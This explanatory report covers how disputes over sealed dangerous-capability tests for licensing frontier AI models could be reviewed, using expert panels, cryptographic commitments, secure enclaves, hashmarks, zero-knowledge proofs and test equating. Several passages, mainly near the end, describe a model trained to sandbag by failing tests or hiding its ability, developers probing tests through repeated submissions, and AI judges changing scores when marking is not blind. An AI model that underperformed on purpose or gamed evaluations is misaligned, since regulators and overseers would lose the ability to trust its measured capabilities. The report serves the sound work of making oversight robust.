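The panel seems the best choice for reading the tasks. Its members would already have clearances when a dispute began, and they would get better at finding faults with each case. Developers should be able to nominate some of them, or the panel will look like part of the agency. The panel can't argue the developer's side, so the developer would still need a cleared lawyer or a special advocate. The developer's own employees should see the threshold and the method but not the live tasks.

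### How closely should they look?

A reader can take the agency's word for most things or check them independently. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far people can rely on an audit of an AI company. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
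|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents and staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, decision or record | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
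| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can't detect a gap between its documents and its practice. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests to check whether it ran them as described. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect determined deception.

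In a dispute over a sealed test, the AAL scale has to be applied to the agency instead of the company, because the agency's work needs checking. A panel that read the agency's description of its marking and found it sensible would provide roughly AAL-1 assurance, which isn't enough to settle a dispute over four marks. The panel should re-mark tasks and rerun some of them, as AAL-2 auditors do. This should take weeks, not months, because the panel has much less to examine than an auditor of a whole company.

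### Conflicts of interest, scarce experts and leaks

Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. It would still let recent employees do narrow technical jobs. A panel judging a sealed test needs a rule that also covers shares in competitors, because an expert who held them would profit if the developer's model stayed off the market.

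Money can also influence auditors less obviously, when they rely on one client for much of their income. Other professions start to worry about independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditing firm that specialises in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that because there are so few companies to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they judge. A panel paid from a levy on all developers would avoid most of this problem.

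The agency's experts can have conflicts of interest too. The experts who wrote SecureBio's virology questions, for example, couldn't independently check their own work. In a small field, the panel may have to recruit from abroad or from related specialities.

Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined this risk for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts and left out access by government regulators. It uses three levels of access to a model:

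- AL1: the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its answers
- AL2: the evaluator can also see some of its internal workings or retrain it on new data
- AL3: the evaluator has full access, including the weights and the training data

The report then rates the security risks of each kind of access. For evaluation data and results, the closest match to a sealed test, it rates the risk of accidental exposure as high and the risk of harmful use as low, though a file of working attack exercises would be more dangerous than typical evaluation data. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, but the report's examples support the concern about accidents. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of guidance on training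 data open to anyone.

To prevent accidents like these, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions, using computers that can't export files, and having passwords expire when the work ends. For models, Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a useful compromise in which an evaluator can run any process on the system but not copy it. A panel could likewise search transcripts and run the marking program on the agency's premises without removing any tasks.

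### Locking the test before it runs

A panel might wonder whether the test it is reading is the one the model took, because the agency could have changed the answer key after the developer complained. The panel can check this using a cryptographic commitment, a published code that will no longer match the hidden file if the file is changed.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly produce a different file that fits the same code. For the 200-task test, it could work like this:

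1. The agency puts the tasks, answer key, marking program, settings and threshold in one file, together with a long random number.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and publishes the code with the date.
3. It receives the model and runs the test.
4. If the developer appeals, the agency gives the file and the random number to the tribunal.
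5. The tribunal runs the formula again. If even one comma in the file has changed, the new code will almost certainly look completely different.

The random number keeps people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file contained only a whole-number percentage threshold, anyone could compute the codes for 0% to 100% and see which one matched the published code. The agency should also make a separate commitment for each task, so that it can later show one task to an expert and prove that it belonged to the original test without revealing the other 199.

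*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, already does much of this. Its makers published a SHA-256 hash that commits them to the numerical details of 1,200 hidden items, and further hashes that commit them to the items' wording and the marking program. Developers can practise on an open set and ask the makers to test their models on the hidden set.

An agency could easily misuse commitments by publishing codes for ten tests, running all ten, and reporting only the one that gave the result it wanted. So before it receives the model, it has to announce which test it will use and how many times it will run it. The developer must also commit to its model before it sees the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a workflow in which a company sees the audit questions before it commits to a model. A developer that wanted a low score could then train the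 model to fail before committing to it.

Committing to a test also locks in its mistakes. In the earlier example of 248 passes out of 400, a commitment would have covered the 30 faulty items along with the 370 sound ones. An agency that corrects an error needs to publish a new code and say what kind of change it made.

### Running the test when neither side trusts the other

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware keeps encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. A developer could put its model in one and an agency could add its questions, and neither would see the other's secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service:

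1. The enclave starts up with published software, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that software.
2. The developer and the tester check the signature. Each then encrypts its material so that only the enclave can open it.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record linking that result to codes for the exact model, questions and test program.

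The prototype worked, but with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the team had to compress to fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. Some of that gap came from other differences in the set-up, and random variation moved the compressed model's score by a few points between runs. A 7.5-point drop could still put a dangerous model under a legal limit, so an enclave is suitable for licensing only if it can run the version the developer intends to release.

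The enclave was also expensive and slow. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the run on an ordinary processor with no enclave. If each of the 200 tasks took 100,000 tokens, the whole test would cost about $1,160 in the enclave, which is trivial for a licensing decision, but it would take 126 days at 1.84 tokens a second. The graphics chip would finish in 28 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

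Engineers have since tried the idea on a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports what it calls the first live deployment, which tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the industry group MLCommons, with the auditing institute AVERI as a partner. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January, similar trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

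This is progress, but a cyberattack test is more demanding than a list of prompts. The model may work for many hours with tools and a practice network, all of which would have to run inside the protected system.

Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. They could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, which would make a false result harder to produce. But each system would hold a copy of the secrets, and an attacker could steal them by breaking into any one of the systems.

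If the enclave released only a total, as the prototype did, a developer would have nothing to contest. A licensing agency should also have the enclave save the full transcripts, encrypted with a key that the tribunal holds.

### Hashed answers and zero-knowledge proofs

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing the questions but hiding the answers. Each expert turns an answer into a code and sends only the code to the organiser. Other experts answer the same questions and send their codes, and the organiser drops any question on which the codes disagree. The organiser publishes the remaining questions with their codes, without having seen any answers. A developer can run its model on the questions, turn the model's answers into codes, and count the matches.

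The answers have to be hard to guess, or an attacker could find them by trying every possibility. They also have to be exact, because a different spelling gives a different code. The standard name of a chemical would work, but a plan for breaking into a network wouldn't, because it could be worded in many ways. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a formula that takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core. If a question had 10,000 plausible answers, trying them all would take about a week on one core but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores. An attacker could also shorten the search by using a good AI model to pick out the most likely answers and trying those first.

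Hashmarks would be a poor basis for a licence. Bricman acknowledges that a developer could lie about its score. It could also train its model to fail the published questions. If all the experts had made the same mistake, nobody could read the answer key to find it. The method is more useful for a developer that sincerely wants to know what its model can do.

Zero-knowledge proofs could deal with the lying, because they show that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used them to show that a model with hidden weights had produced particular answers. Their examples included image classifiers and a very small language model. But the test questions in their system are public, so it protects the developer's secret weights but not an agency's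 secret test.

The proofs are also slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of almost nine minutes to produce a proof for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on just 16 tokens of text. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing method called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. If each new token were proved separately, as South and colleagues do, a 10,000-token answer would need about 45 days of computing at 388 seconds per token, though many machines could share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI* also offers a method that needs only milliseconds, but it relies on assumptions supported by the paper's experiments rather than on the usual cryptographic assumptions. A court might reasonably want stronger evidence before a developer lost a licence.

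| Technique | What a tribunal could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The agency hasn't changed the test since it published the code | The agency may not have run that test, or may have run it badly |
| Secure enclave | This model got this result on this test, if the hardware is sound | The settings may have been unsuitable |
| Hashmark | A given answer matches the one the experts agreed on | The developer may have misreported its model's answers |
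| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with these hidden weights produced these outputs | The developer may have trained that model to fail |

None of these techniques shows that a question is valid or that a pass is related to real harm, so people still have to read the tasks. An enclave, for example, would run a test with a wrong answer key and sign the result.

### Replacing a test without changing the standard

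If an agency uses one secret test for years, the test will eventually leak. The agency can instead keep several complete versions, called forms, and regularly switch to a new one. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam for AI models with published rules on the interface, computing budget, scoring and syllabus. Developers would submit a frozen model before the organisers revealed any problems, and the organisers would publish the problems afterwards.

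A licensing test would need to differ from the Olympiad in two ways. The agency would have to disclose the types of task in advance, although the Olympiad's organisers may hide them. It also couldn't release every problem afterwards. When it released old cyberattack tasks, anyone could use the original commitment to confirm that these were the ones it had used. For dangerous biology questions, it could publish the results of the panel's review instead.

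Developers also need an open practice set that matches the live forms in kind and difficulty. Makers of school and professional exams face the same statistical problem, which they call equating. They work out which score on one form shows the same ability as a given score on another.

Suppose the agency runs the same ten reference models on an old form and a new one. On the old form they average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On the new form they average 54%, with a standard deviation of 12. The usual linear method treats scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the average. A score of 60% on the old form is two-thirds of a standard deviation above average, and the same position on the new form is 54 + (⅔ × 12), or 62%. A model that scores 61% on the new form is therefore under the old 60% limit. Without this adjustment, the model would be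 over the limit, and the agency would have made the law stricter just by changing the questions.

AI models suit equating because the same model can take both forms without getting tired or remembering the first. But ten models are a small sample. If the gap between a model's two scores had a standard deviation of five points across models, the average gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, enough to change the result for a model near the limit.

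Matching is hardest for the rare expert tasks that matter most. If no reference model can solve either of two tasks, they look equally hard, even if one is barely out of reach and the other is far beyond any current model. The agency could ask human experts to rate the tasks, but a task that takes a person a week may be easy for a model that knows the relevant software. *MedPhysBench* largely avoids this problem because a program generates its items, so its makers can produce a new hidden set by changing a secret key. Nobody knows how to write a program that generates original attacks on a power grid. For such tasks, the agency may have to keep part of the old form in use and compare each new model's results on the old and new tasks.

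### One procedure from notice to appeal

An agency could combine these methods in the following procedure.

1. **Publish the standard.** Before developers begin training, the agency publishes the duty, the capability, the threshold, the method and a practice set. It also publishes a rule for very close scores.
2. **Check and lock a form.** Some members of the standing panel read the next live form and correct it. The agency then publishes a commitment to it.
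3. **Freeze the model.** The developer hands over the version it plans to release, and both sides record a code that identifies it.
4. **Run the test.** The agency runs it as many times as it said it would, in an enclave if one is fast enough, and keeps every transcript.
5. **Give notice.** The developer receives the score for each group of tasks, the settings, and the end date of any temporary hold on release.
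6. **Hear the developer.** The developer says which settings or groups of tasks it disputes and sends its practice results.
7. **Review the marks.** Panel members who didn't approve the form check the commitment. They then read the disputed group and a random sample of the other tasks.
8. **Decide.** The panel reports a corrected score and explains each change in general terms. The agency then issues its decision.
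9. **Appeal.** A court hears arguments about the meaning of the statute in public. It examines the tasks in a closed session, where a cleared lawyer argues for the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a process similar to steps 6 to 8 for company audits. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, the record shows how the auditors dealt with its objections, and an arbitrator can settle what remains. The panel should also mark without knowing whose model it is judging. In a pilot study for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), AI models acting as judges changed some of their scores once the marking was no longer blind. Human experts might also change their scores if they knew a model came from a company they disliked.

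### A developer that fails by four marks

For example, the earlier model passed 124 of 200 tasks, four over the limit. Its developer disputes the score on the web-server group, where the model passed 47 tasks, compared with 30 on the practice test.

The panel confirms that the file matches the published code, which rules out later tampering. Two members read the 50 web-server tasks and a random 30 of the others. In seven of the web-server tasks, all of which the model had passed, a set-up mistake had left the administrator's password in a file that the model could open. The panel removes the passwords and reruns those seven tasks. The model passes only two, which lowers its score to 119.

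In the random sample, the panel finds one correct answer that the marking program had rejected, which brings the score back to 120. One such error in 30 tasks suggests there might be about five among the 150 outside the disputed group, so the panel has to read the remaining 120 tasks too. It finds no more errors, so the score stays at exactly 60%, just within the limit.

Under the agency's published rule, a corrected score within two points of the limit leads to a second form, and both forms count equally. If the forms are equally hard, 121 or more passes on the second would mean the developer needs a licence after all. The model passes 112, for a total of 232 out of 400, or 58%, and the agency lifts its hold.

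The agency might object that a real attacker would use a password left in a file. That is a disagreement about which skill the law regulates, not a marking error for the panel to settle, and a court can hear it in public without anyone describing the tasks. If the published method requires a model to break in without a password, the developer should win. If the method doesn't cover this, the agency can clarify it for future tests, but it would have a weak case for penalising this developer.

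### Would it work under pressure?

At an hour per task, one pair of readers would need five weeks to review all 200 tasks, while three pairs could finish in less than two weeks. This is fast enough for a model that isn't yet on sale, if the panel already has its clearances. If a released model seems to be helping attackers now, the agency may have to restrict it first and start the review the same day. The restriction should end on a fixed date unless the panel agrees to extend it. The agency can still lock the test in an emergency, because computing the code for a file takes seconds.

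The cost looks manageable. Twelve experts working 20 days a year at $300 an hour would cost $576,000, within the range *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for a single audit at its lowest level. They could do nearly five full reviews a year, with two people reading every task. Writing new forms would probably cost more. An agency that expected dozens of disputes a year would need a larger panel and should also investigate why its tests led to so many disputes.

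A developer might also try to use the procedure to learn how to beat the test, since it sees scores even though it never sees a live task. Bricman describes how someone who learns only the number of correct answers can find out which ones were right by changing one at a time and checking whether the total drops. A developer could try something similar by submitting many slightly different versions of a model. The agency can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and using a new form each time. It can also bar panel members from working on the developer's models, and check whether the next model does much worse on tasks the panel has read than on the rest.

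The practice set is harder to protect because it has to resemble the real test. A developer could use it to train a model to hide its ability across the whole subject, and the model would then fail even tasks that nobody had leaked. Restricting who may read the live form would not prevent this. Testers would have a better chance of finding the hidden skill if they could briefly retrain the model on similar tasks and test it again. They would need at least AL2 access to do that, so a developer that wants the agency to open its test to outside experts should expect to give the agency this access.
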